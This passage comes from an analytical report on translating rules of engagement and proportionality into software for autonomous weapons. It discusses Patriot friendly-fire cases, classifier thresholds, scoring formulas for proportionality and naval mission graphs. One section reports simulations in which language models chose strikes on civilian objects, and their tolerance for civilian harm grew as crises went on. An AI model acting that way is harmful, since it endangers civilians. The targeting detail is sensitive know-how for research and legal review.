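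The other large choice in translating the rules is whether permission is enough for an attack. Arkin and colleagues insist that a lethal action by an unmanned system must be obligatory, because "permissibility alone is inadequate". They want every attack to serve a stated need of the mission and a person to be responsible for it. Before launch, the operator must read each obligation that could lead to an attack, along with its justification, and tick a box to accept it.

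Real ROE mostly give permission, as the Sanremo and American rules on declared hostile forces do. Loading either rule into the governor would require rewriting it as an obligation, like "Enemy convoys must be engaged" in the hospital test.

This does little harm inside the governor, which checks only attacks that the control software has already proposed. An obligation works there as a narrow permission. But other parts of the robot can query the same databases. If the planning software treated "must be engaged" as an instruction, it would send the drone to look for convoys that the commander was content to leave alone. A safer record would list the attack as permitted and state the mission's need for it in a separate field.

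Arkin and colleagues place "great responsibility" on the people who write ROE for such systems and on those who translate them into code. They say errors in describing or passing on ROE have often contributed to soldiers' deaths and violations of the law. Their tick boxes only partly address this danger, because an operator may approve a clear explanation when the logical form behind it means something else.

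### How a sensor reading becomes a predicate

In both tests, the simulated sensors had correctly identified the target before the governor received it. The designers call accurate identification, with a measure of its uncertainty, a major assumption of their work.

In this design, the sensors assign each target a class, such as "combatant", and a certainty score, λ. The staff set a threshold, τ, for each class before the mission. The predicate "the target is a combatant" becomes true when λ reaches τ. If the score is below τ, the drone is not allowed to attack, though it could move to get a better view.

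A higher threshold protects civilians better but misses more fighters. How well it protects civilians also depends on how many are present. Suppose that with a threshold of 0.5, a classifier marks 95% of fighters and 10% of civilians as fighters, and that with a threshold of 0.9, it marks 80% of fighters and 2% of civilians as fighters. The table shows the results of both thresholds for 1,000 people.

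| Civilians present | Marked as fighters at 0.5 | Share who are civilians | Marked as fighters at 0.9 | Share who are civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 525 | 10% | 410 | 2% |
| 900 | 185 | 49% | 98 | 18% |
| 990 | 109 | 91% | 28 | 71% |

In the bottom row, the stricter setting finds eight of the ten fighters but also marks about 20 of the 990 civilians as fighters. The software is as accurate as it was in the top row, but almost everyone in front of the camera is now a civilian, so its rare mistakes outnumber its correct identifications.

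The meaning of a score also changes with the ratio of civilians to fighters. Suppose engineers tuned the classifier on equal numbers of each, so that a score of 0.9 meant odds of nine to one that the person was a fighter. In a town where civilians outnumber fighters nine to one, the same evidence gives even odds (9 × 1/9 = 1). Where civilians outnumber fighters 99 to one, it gives odds of one to eleven, or a probability of about 8%.

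An order that requires "90% certainty" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which population the figure applies to. Allies using the same classifier and threshold could still kill civilians at very different rates if one patrols a city and another a desert. To keep the risk constant, a coalition would have to vary the threshold by area, and by time of day in places such as a market that is busy only in the mornings.

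### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The clearest public evidence on these problems comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. A Patriot battery combines a radar, a control station and missile launchers. Its software turns radar data into something close to predicates. The U.S. Army's *FM 44-15-1*, a Patriot manual from the 1980s, lists aircraft classes ranging from several grades of friend through "unknown" to "hostile".

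What a crew may do about an "unknown" depends on the weapon control setting, of which American and NATO air defenders use three.

| Setting | Crews may fire at |
|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything they have not identified as friendly |
| Weapons tight | Only targets they have identified as hostile |
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a direct order |

When an aircraft's identity is unknown, "free" permits an attack and "tight" forbids it. A commander can switch between them without changing the software that classifies aircraft. All three settings allow self-defence, so even under "hold" a crew may fire on an aircraft that they believe is attacking them.

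Patriot also has two operating modes, described in *Patriot Wars* by John Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where nobody expected to meet friendly aircraft.

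#### The Tornado

On 22 March 2003, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it displayed on their screen as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which should reply automatically. They got no answer and fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

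In simplified form, the battery was applying two rules:

```
flight path like an anti-radiation missile's, and no IFF reply   =>   anti-radiation missile
anti-radiation missile approaching the battery                   =>   P engage (self-defence)
```

Both conditions of the upper rule were true. The Tornado had met the criteria in the computer simply by starting its descent. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that these criteria were "very broad" because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. It concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq.

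The missing reply was also ambiguous, because neither an enemy missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder answers IFF queries. The inquiry found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered a query at any point in its mission, and thought a power failure was the most likely cause. Some failures of this kind gave no warning in the cockpit, so the crew may not have known that they needed to follow the procedures for returning without IFF.

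A second identification code might have saved the aircraft. All coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code called Mode 1 as well as the encrypted Mode 4, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. These limited communications may have made the codes harder to get, and they left the crew with less information about nearby air traffic.

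The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had focused on generic threats instead of false alarms, and taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The British and American inquiries agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but they drew different lessons. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification and found no negligence. The British inquiry treated the transponder as one factor among several and criticised the rules as "not robust enough" to prevent a crew from mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile and firing in self-defence. The British account is more useful for encoding rules because transponders will fail again, and a rule that classifies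 an aircraft as hostile when it sends no transponder signal will then produce the same result.

The British inquiry found that the Tornado had followed the published speed and height procedures, but that the people who wrote those procedures had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) had earlier stated that the aircraft reportedly failed to return through the zone cleared for friendly aircraft.

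The ethical governor would probably have permitted this missile launch, because it checks the logic of an attack and cannot correct a false predicate such as a mistaken identification. The target was recorded as identified, no encoded prohibition matched it, and defending the soldiers in the battery would have counted as an obligation to fire.

#### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before each launch. According to Hawley, they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

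On 2 April, a false ballistic missile track appeared, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft.

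Central Command's summary, as given in a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, describes a different initial error. The battery mistook the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile, and the coordination centre then made the same mistake. In both accounts, a false predicate passed from one post to another uncorrected, but only Hawley's explains why the order to prepare became an order to fire. The director's words were clear to a person, but their effect depended on a switch setting that he had either forgotten or never known. An encoded order therefore has to include the state of the machine that will receive it, such as that switch setting.

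An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he could have stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what they were trained to do.

#### One error in twenty thousand flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's whole record in the war. The system engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and almost certainly succeeded every time. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days.

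Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,500. The error rate per observation was even lower, because several batteries could see each flight. But as Hawley notes, the two shootings were also two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%. The example with fighters and civilians works the same way, except that here the friendly side outnumbered the enemy by more than 4,000 to one. To keep wrong engagements below 1% of the total in the same conditions, Patriot would have needed to make at most one such error in about 450,000 sorties.

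The Board blamed the encrypted IFF system, which had "performed very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises. The Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that air-defence systems shared far less data than people assumed, and that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control.

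Giving operators more control helps only if they can use it. *Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, describes an Army Research Laboratory team that blamed designers for automating functions without considering what that left for people to do, and crews for misusing the automation. Hawley goes further, arguing that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, and that people are bad at watching a screen for hours and then judging a rare event in seconds. A person decided to fire on the Tornado, but the Patriot crew's training gave them little reason to doubt the symbol on their screen.

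McCarthy's 2013 MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, uses a theory of accidents that fits both cases. According to this theory, accidents most often happen when a controller's model of a process no longer matches the process. On that view, replacing the faulty transponder would have saved one aircraft without correcting the battery's model of the airspace.

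After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's fire, barred the batteries from engaging anything without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This removed the rule under which Patriot had shot down the Tornado and killed its crew. In Hawley's view, it also made Patriot nearly useless, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask for approval. No more missiles came, so nobody learned how the new rule would have affected missile defence.

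### What current weapons check

The Army also made technical changes. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio links to the headquarters that identify aircraft and authorise engagements, and software that classifies airborne objects better. Hawley reports that trainees now learn to question the system's classifications, although training is not much longer than before. He also reports that similar limits on Patriot's authority to fire were still in place in 2017. In *Controlling armed robots*, he describes the Army as slowly backing away from the fully automatic mode.

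Criteria tight enough to spare every friendly pilot might still let through a real anti-radiation missile, which the U.S. Army (2020) calls the greatest threat to radars like those its air defenders use. The Army also warns that identification becomes harder when both sides fly the same types of aircraft.

Other American autonomous weapons use a simpler check. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, a 2021 paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that these weapons compare what their sensors detect with a library of approved targets and attack only if they find a match. The CAPTOR mine, for example, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, listened for submarines and ignored surface ships. Users of these weapons also limit the area and duration of the search.

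Such a library is a very small set of encoded rules that permits a few classes of target and forbids everything else, so an unknown object is safe by default. But it has no rule about surrender or a hospital near the target, so a commander has to settle such questions when choosing where and when to use the weapon. That works best where there are few civilians, as in deep water. The Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS, a small missile designed to hunt for launchers across 62 square miles, because officials feared that it would hit the wrong things as the search covered more area or lasted longer.

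Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system can also select and engage targets under human supervision, and CNAS reports that both can return quickly to human control. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for real oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, and calls for certification before the military awards a contract. The loss of the Tornado supports this argument, because no operator could have rewritten the criteria for identifying missiles in a minute. An ally that buys such a system may get criteria written for another country's enemies.

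None of these public descriptions includes a rule-by-rule test like the governor's. Secret systems may have one, and decision aids may apply ROE in ways that armed forces do not disclose. But the public evidence suggests that fielded weapons mostly check what a target is and where it is, and that people apply the rest of the ROE.

CNAS hopes that AI will make identification more accurate. It cites an analysis that attributed about half of the civilian casualties caused by American forces in Afghanistan to misidentification, mostly by human operators. Allies also still shoot at each other. On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack, and all six aircrew survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggested a ground battery. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's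 *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible.

*U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. The pilot survived, and the military is still investigating. It has not disclosed what the attacking crew saw, whether software classified the F-16 as hostile, or what setting the crew was operating under.

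## Writing proportionality and precautions as formulas

The law of armed conflict gives no unit for civilian harm or military advantage, and no figure for when the harm is "excessive". Software that applies the proportionality rule therefore needs a scale for harm, a scale for advantage and a cut-off.

### Arkin's table and the convoy

Arkin's ethical governor looks up the cut-off in a table. Each target has a level of military necessity from 1 (low) to 5 (high), and the software assigns the expected collateral damage to one of four grades.

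| Military necessity | No damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

Arkin and colleagues call these values purely hypothetical, but the layout has problems that better values might not fix. Levels 3 and 4 give the same results. Level 5 permits high damage with no upper limit, but under the law civilian harm counts however great the military advantage.

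In the convoy test, the enemy vehicles are close to the hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The mission's necessity level is 2, so the governor may accept only low damage. It tries the most effective weapon first, a 500-pound guided bomb with a 90% chance of neutralising a small convoy. The designers assumed that the bomb damages buildings within 500 feet and can injure or kill civilians within 2,000 feet. The governor selects a release point that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi, and permits the attack.

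The governor's search stops at the first weapon that gives an acceptable result. It finds the least harmful place to drop the bomb but never compares the bomb with the drone's four Hellfire missiles, which endanger civilians only within 20 feet. Each Hellfire has a 20% chance of success, so four independent shots would have a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴). A lawyer checking for feasible precautions would want to know whether that chance was high enough to justify using the missiles instead and sparing the taxi.

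The labels are also ambiguous. Arkin and colleagues describe the mission's necessity as "relatively low" in the set-up and as "moderate" in the convoy test. If someone took "moderate" to mean level 3, the table would permit medium damage. Zając (2023), a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, objects that such tables only move the vagueness from "excessive" to the names of the grades. He is right, although a table lets a lawyer dispute the cut-offs before the drone takes off.

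### A test for each legal rule

*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) replaces the grades with continuous numbers. It bases its model on NATO's targeting cycle, in which staffs set goals, analyse targets, choose weapons, strike and assess the results.

The software first lists the options, each of which combines a target, a weapon and a way of delivering it. It removes any option aimed directly at protected people or objects, then predicts the possible results of each remaining option and the probability of each result. A scoring function rates each result for military advantage and effect on civilians. Engineers can write this function as a formula, using inputs such as the weapon's power and the number of people nearby, or train it on results that people have already scored. For each option, the software then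 multiplies each score by the probability of that result and adds the products to get an expected value.

Suppose a large bomb has a 90% chance of destroying a command post worth 10 points of military advantage, so its expected advantage is 9. The blast has a 95% chance of killing four civilians and a 5% chance of also igniting a fuel store and killing 24 in total, so the expected number of civilian deaths is 5 (0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 24).

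Five tests then apply to each option. The table uses the simpler notation from *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, 2022), which compares advantage with harm directly.

| Test | An option passes if |
|---|---|
| Target choice | No other target offers a similar advantage with less harm to civilians |
| Proportionality | Harm divided by advantage is no more than a set limit, *p* |
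| Least harm | No other option has a lower ratio of harm to advantage |
| Treaty filter | It has no feature, such as a type of munition, on the state's forbidden list |
| Commander's goals | It reaches the minimum that the commander has set for each value |

The target-choice test encodes Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I. If several options pass everything, the software ranks them by military advantage.

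In this invented example, *p* is 0.5 deaths per point of advantage, the commander requires at least 5 points, and the state has renounced cluster munitions.

| Option | Expected advantage | Expected deaths | Deaths per point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb on command post, by day | 9 | 5.0 | 0.56 | Fails proportionality |
| Small missile on command post, by day | 7 | 1.4 | 0.20 | Fails target choice |
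| Small missile on radio relay | 7 | 0.7 | 0.10 | Fails least harm |
| Small missile on command post, at night | 6 | 0.3 | 0.05 | Passes |
| Cluster shells on command post, at night | 8 | 2.0 | 0.25 | Fails treaty filter |
| Small missile on lone supply truck | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Fails commander's goals |

The small missile by day fails because attacking the radio relay offers the same advantage with half the deaths. The night attack is then preferred to the relay because it has a lower ratio.

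In this example, any value of *p* from 0.05 upwards gives the same answer, because the least-harm test has already picked out the useful option with the least expected harm. The limit affects only whether to attack at all, and only when even that option is very harmful. The commander's minimum has more effect. Raising it from 5 points to 6.5 rules out the night attack, so the relay is chosen instead and expected deaths more than double, although no rule about civilians has changed.

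The example also shows a flaw in how Zurek and colleagues combine the tests. They apply each test to the full list of options, so only the truck, which has the lowest ratio, passes the least-harm test. But the truck doesn't meet the commander's goals, so no option passes all five tests, and the software reports that no lawful and useful attack exists. The table avoids this by applying the least-harm test last, to the options that passed the others. The software's mistake is on the side of not attacking, but a commander who kept getting false refusals would probably switch the test off.

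Another setting can cause the opposite error. The model leaves out results whose probability is below a chosen threshold, to limit the calculation to reasonably likely outcomes. If the software left out anything with a chance of 5% or less, it would omit the fuel store. The large bomb's expected deaths would fall from 5 to 3.8 and its ratio from 0.56 to 0.42, so it would pass the proportionality test. A lawyer therefore needs to approve the threshold too, even though engineers might treat it as a way to save computing time.

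### An inequality printed backwards

The proportionality test in the 2023 article contains an error because it replaces harm with civilian welfare, a score that rises as harm falls. An attack passes the printed test if its expected advantage is *at most* *p* times the expected civilian welfare. With *p* = 1 and a welfare score of 5, an attack with an advantage of 4 passes and one with an advantage of 8 fails. The harm is the same in both cases, so the second attack fails only because its advantage is greater.

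The publisher's PDF and web page both print the inequality this way, but it is almost certainly a slip. It contradicts the article's own text, which describes attacks as illegal when harm is excessive compared with advantage, and the 2022 formula by the same three authors. The article's cross-references to its formulas are also off by three, which suggests that someone renumbered the formulas late.

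Reversing the inequality does not fix the test. An attack with an advantage of 8 and a welfare score of 5 would then pass, but it would fail if the planners reduced the harm and so raised the score to 9. The correct version follows from the 2022 formula. Zurek and colleagues describe welfare as inversely proportional to harm, so in the simplest case harm equals 1 divided by welfare.

```
2022 paper:           harm / advantage <= p
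2023, as printed:     advantage <= p × welfare
2023, corrected:      advantage × welfare >= 1 / p
```

The corrected version uses the same product as the article's least-harm test, which points the right way.

Even so, averaging an inverted score is risky. Suppose one strike will certainly kill two civilians, while another is equally likely to kill one or nine. The second kills five on average, but its average welfare score is 0.56 (half of 1 + 1/9), higher than the first strike's 0.5. The software would therefore rate the second strike as better for civilians. Scoring a strike that harms nobody would also require dividing by zero. It is safer to estimate harm directly and require that expected harm be no more than *p* times expected advantage.

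An engineer can catch such errors without knowing the right value of *p*. An attack that passed must still pass if the advantage rises and the harm stays the same, or if the harm falls and the advantage stays the same. The printed formula fails the first of these checks, and its reversed version fails the second. Swapping the names of two targets should also not change which one the software selects. The target-choice formula in the 2022 paper fails this check because it selects whichever target comes second when the two offer different advantages. Each check takes a few lines of code, and staffs could run them alongside other validation methods before every mission.

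*Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (Zurek, Mohajeriparizi and colleagues, 2022) presents a formal model with an experimental verification, which the 2023 article cites as covering some of its tests. But such an experiment can only show that software applies the tests as intended. Zurek and colleagues say the main difficulty is scoring the results for advantage and harm, which they call the most controversial part of their approach.

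### Who sets the limit

A committee faced the same difficulty in 2000, when it advised the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. NATO aircraft had flown 10,484 strike sorties, and about 500 civilians had died. The committee did not recommend investigating any incident.

The committee considered proportionality much easier to state than to apply. An attacker may not bomb a refugee camp just because its residents knit socks for soldiers, and a farmer ploughing nearby does not make an ammunition dump immune. Between these extremes, the committee doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would give the same relative weight to military advantage and civilian injury. It also thought commanders with different doctrines, combat experience or national military histories would sometimes disagree in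 close cases. It recommended the judgment of a "reasonable military commander" as the standard.

That standard suits a court, which can accept a range of reasonable answers after the event. Software needs a single answer beforehand, so a coalition would have to agree on how to score military advantage as well as on *p*. Suppose two allies both accept a limit of 0.5 deaths per point and consider a strike that would probably kill three civilians. If one ally's officers score the advantage at 9 points and the other's score it at 5, the ratios are 0.33 and 0.6, and the strike passes only the first ally's test. If engineers train the scoring function on examples that officers have rated, everyone who uses the software will be relying on the military judgments of those officers' country.

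The scales differ even more when they include cultural heritage. Zając suggests that reasonable people might value saving Notre-Dame at one life or at ten, but hardly at a thousand. Suppose an attack worth 9 points would kill one civilian and destroy a museum. The ratio is 0.22 if the museum counts as one death, but 1.22, more than twice the limit, if it counts as ten.

The committee also asked how much risk to their own forces commanders must accept to reduce civilian casualties. For part of the campaign, NATO aircraft stayed above 15,000 feet, where crews might not be able to verify a target with the naked eye. The committee saw nothing inherently unlawful in flying above the reach of air defences, and concluded that modern technology had let crews distinguish targets properly in the vast majority of cases. Zurek and colleagues include no separate variable for danger to one's own troops.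 A state could include it in military advantage, but would then have to decide how many foreign civilians one of its soldiers is worth. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, whom Zając quotes, puts the figure at roughly one. An ally that used three would permit strikes that Hurka's rule forbids, and a single score for advantage would hide the difference.

Allies must also decide which deaths to count. If a strike on a bridge cuts the power to a city, some people may die because they cannot call an ambulance. Zając would count those deaths, but he acknowledges that some legal scholars would not.

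Zając proposes a simpler method that needs no general value of *p*. For an attack on a specific target, a commander decides in advance how much collateral damage would be excessive, and the weapon only estimates the damage and compares it with that limit. For conventional battles, he suggests "price tags" that assign an acceptable level of damage to each type of enemy equipment. This seems more practical for a coalition, because a legal adviser can dispute "no more than two deaths for this launcher" more easily than a ratio between abstract scores. Allies would still set different limits, but they could see how those limits differ.

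A fixed limit does not account for any change in a target's value after launch. Zając replies that a human pilot who loses contact also acts on old orders. That is fair, but a pilot may notice that the enemy is already retreating, which a weapon that only estimates damage would not detect.

Assaad and Dorsey (2025) are more sceptical in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, writing that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality and collateral damage estimation into these systems, and that doing so is arguably impossible. Zając partly disagrees, noting that armed forces already use software to estimate collateral damage. He calls this "physics, not ethics", because the software predicts the effects of a blast and people judge whether they are excessive. But the prediction depends on knowing who is in the targeted building, and Assaad and Dorsey doubt that any test data can capture how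 civilians move through a battlefield.

### Casualty limits in Gaza

Armed forces also set numerical limits on how many civilians human commanders may put at risk. In December 2024, the New York Times, which had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that the Israeli military loosened its limits immediately after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to GDN Online's summary, mid-ranking officers received authority to strike a wide range of targets even if this put up to 20 civilians at risk of being killed. For example, officers could attack ordinary fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, rather than only when the fighters were alone outside.

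Firstpost reports that the high command knowingly approved a few strikes that put as many as 100 civilians at risk. The military also removed its daily limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger. According to GMA Network, the military acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October, but said its forces had consistently used means and methods that "adhere to the rules of law".

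The investigation drew on data from the monitoring group Airwars. According to Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, the group had documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. That figure shows that very deadly strikes were common, but the legal test depends on what the officers expected when they approved them, which the figure doesn't show. According to The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*, the investigation found that the military had relied on contested methods to estimate the risk to civilians. A limit of 20 offers little protection if the software or analyst counts 10 people in a building that holds 40.

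A limit like this determines which officer may approve a strike, but the officer must still judge whether the expected deaths are proportionate to the value of the target. An engineer who encoded only the limit would remove that step, because every strike with an estimate of 20 deaths or fewer would pass. For a low-ranking fighter worth one point on the scale used earlier, that would allow 20 deaths per point, forty times the limit in the worked example.

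The daily limit has no equivalent in the model by Zurek and colleagues, which judges each attack separately. Under that model, if ten strikes in a day each pass, all ten are allowed, however many civilians they kill in total. The committee on the NATO bombing thought that a series of lawful attacks does not become a crime merely because there are many of them, but it accepted an overall assessment of civilian victims against the goals of a campaign. To support such an assessment, a system would have to keep a running total across all the allies' strikes.

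### Limits inside language models

A decision aid built on a language model may have no explicit limit. Tests of whether such models can identify the rule do not show how much harm they would classify as excessive. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark for military uses of language models, includes a question about an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians for a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model can give that answer without assessing whether 15 deaths are excessive.

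In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 play nations in 90 simulated crises and scored the civilian harm in the strikes they selected. The average harm score was 28.4 for Llama and 17.6 for Gemini. Llama also selected 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, compared with Gemini's 0.90. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk.

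The change in the harm scores matters more than the scores themselves, because all three models are now old and Drinkall does not claim that the results predict how models adapted for military use would behave. In the simulations, the models' tolerance for civilian harm rose by two-thirds, from an average score of 16.5 in the early turns of a crisis to 27.7 in the late ones. This happened without anyone changing a setting, whereas an officer has to change *p* deliberately, and the change leaves a record.

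## Turning commander's intent into a mission a machine can run

Most of the encodings described so far judge an attack that a person or another program has already proposed, but commander's intent has to help a subordinate find a new action when the plan fails. A prohibition such as "do not fire within 500 metres of the hospital" can be applied by checking each proposed shot. Following an intent such as "keep the strait open until the convoy has passed" involves thinking of possible actions, predicting their results, and rejecting those that would not achieve the goal. Planners cannot list beforehand every situation in which intent will be needed, because it matters most in the ones they failed to foresee.

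*Programmed to Obey*, by the law professors Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), points out that the law of armed conflict permits force against lawful targets but obliges nobody to use it. The paper objects that autonomous weapons would systematically use force to the full extent authorised, even if they followed the law better than people do. A machine that has only permissions and prohibitions has no reason to hold back. The law does not supply a purpose, so the machine's instructions need to include the commander's in some form.

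### Missions as graphs of goals

The most fully documented attempt comes from the Naval Postgraduate School, which has worked on unmanned submarines since the early 1990s. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes how two vehicles shaped the method. The first, Phoenix, carried a separate computer whose software filled the role of the submarine's commander and derived specific actions from general rules. The software worked at sea, but the team concluded that nobody can, in general, prove such software correct for a given mission.

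Its successor, Aries, used simpler logic with a fixed set of steps. If a mission has five steps in a row and each can only succeed or fail, there are at most 32 combinations of outcomes (2⁵), so engineers can check them all. The team gave up the ability to work out a new plan, which is part of what makes a human commander useful, so that people could verify the missions.

The software has three levels, modelled on the crew of a naval vessel. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) compares the lowest, the execution level, to junior crew members who carry out orders like "left rudder 30 degrees". The tactical level combines these actions into tasks, such as searching an area. The strategic level fills the captain's role by deciding which task comes next.

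At the strategic level, a mission is a graph of goals. The vehicle pursues one goal at a time and leaves it by one of three exits: success, failure or constraint (which the project also calls "exception"). The failure exit is for irrecoverable failures, so a vehicle whose engine does not start at first stays in the same goal. According to *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017), the constraint exit can mean that continuing would be unethical, that time has run out, or that the vehicle cannot tell whether it has succeeded. Separating constraint from failure is useful because a vehicle with a broken sonar should probably go home, while one that finds fishing boats in its search area could search somewhere else.

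Planners write missions in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), a structured text format that both people and programs can read. Brutzman (2020), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare*, lists twelve types of goal, including Search, Patrol, Jam and Attack, and gives a short example. It looks like this in simplified form, without the constraint exits:

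```
goal 1   Search area A           success -> goal 2    failure -> goal 3
goal 2   Take sample in area A   success -> goal 3    failure -> recovery
goal 3   Search area B           success -> goal 4    failure -> goal 4
goal 4   Rendezvous in area C    success -> recovery  failure -> recovery
```

Other software translates the mission into programming languages such as Java, Lisp and Prolog, so vehicles from different makers could run it. All of the school's work on the project is open source, which would let an ally inspect every exit and change its own copy.

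The graph captures part of the commander's intent, because each exit specifies what to do if a step fails. But it records only what the planners decided, not why. For example, a vehicle that finds nothing in area A moves on to area B whether it is looking for a mine or a drowning sailor.

### A published counter-piracy mission

The project has four practice scenarios of increasing difficulty: finding a sailor overboard, tracking a lifeboat, defending a merchant ship from pirates, and protecting a hospital ship from a deception. The Naval Postgraduate School has published the piracy mission in the form that its reasoning software reads. It has 49 goals, of which three are final states. This is the main route:

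| Stage | What the vehicle does | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Finds the merchant ship, reports its position and marks it with a beacon | Starts tracking |
| Track | Follows the ship from beyond small-arms range | Starts the warning phase if its task changes |
| Classify | Photographs nearby boats and classifies each as friend, foe, neutral or unknown | Warns the pirates if a human commander approves the classifications, otherwise returns to tracking |
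| Warn | Uses a loudspeaker, lights, a siren, smoke and radio | Observes the response |
| Respond | Checks whether the pirates are retreating or attacking | Returns to tracking if they retreat, counterattacks if they attack, otherwise keeps watching or fires a warning shot |
| Counterattack | Attacks the boats in priority order, shooting "to disable or kill" | Returns to tracking if the pirates retreat |

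The requirement for human approval appears only in a comment, so a program that follows the exits would continue to the warnings whenever the classification goal returned "success", even without that approval. The authority to use lethal force is also only in comments, and the mission has no entries for constraints. The ontology includes a concept called "Intended Outcome", but this mission does not use it, so the commander's purpose is in a comment too.

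Of the 46 goals that have exits, 28 lead to the same place whether they succeed or fail. That is harmless for a routine report, but one of the 28 is "Confirm Mission Authorities", so a vehicle that fails to confirm its authority still goes on to classify the boats. The likely cause is a default in the diagrams for these missions. In *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams*, Brutzman and McGhee (2019) explain that if a planner defines no failure condition, failure "matches Success". The later request for human approval limits the damage here, but this is a poor default for an armed vehicle.

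The exception exits show how little of the intent the graph contains. In 41 of the 46 goals, they send the vehicle to its recovery point. If the vehicle is about to break a rule while defending the merchant ship, it leaves, although it could stop shooting, stay nearby and keep reporting. A human captain who understood the purpose would probably stay.

Four goals are unreachable because no exit leads to them. Three deal with low fuel, and the fourth is where people monitoring the counterattack can interrupt or override it. The diagrams include exits for low fuel and show the human check as part of the counterattack, so the team probably lost these links when turning the diagrams into code. In the diagrams, human controllers can also assign the next task directly, so they might still be able to stop the counterattack.

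These are mistakes in a research prototype, and the format makes them easy to find. The mission has 138 exits, few enough for an officer to read, and a short program could trace every route from the first goal.

### What the proofs assume

The reasoning software relies on an ontology, a formal vocabulary of concepts and the relations allowed between them. Planners record two kinds of fact about each vehicle. "canExecute" means that the vehicle can complete a particular goal, and "canIdentify" means that it can recognise when it is about to violate a particular constraint. The central rule is:

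```
a vehicle can perform a mission only if
    it canExecute every goal   and   it canIdentify every constraint
```

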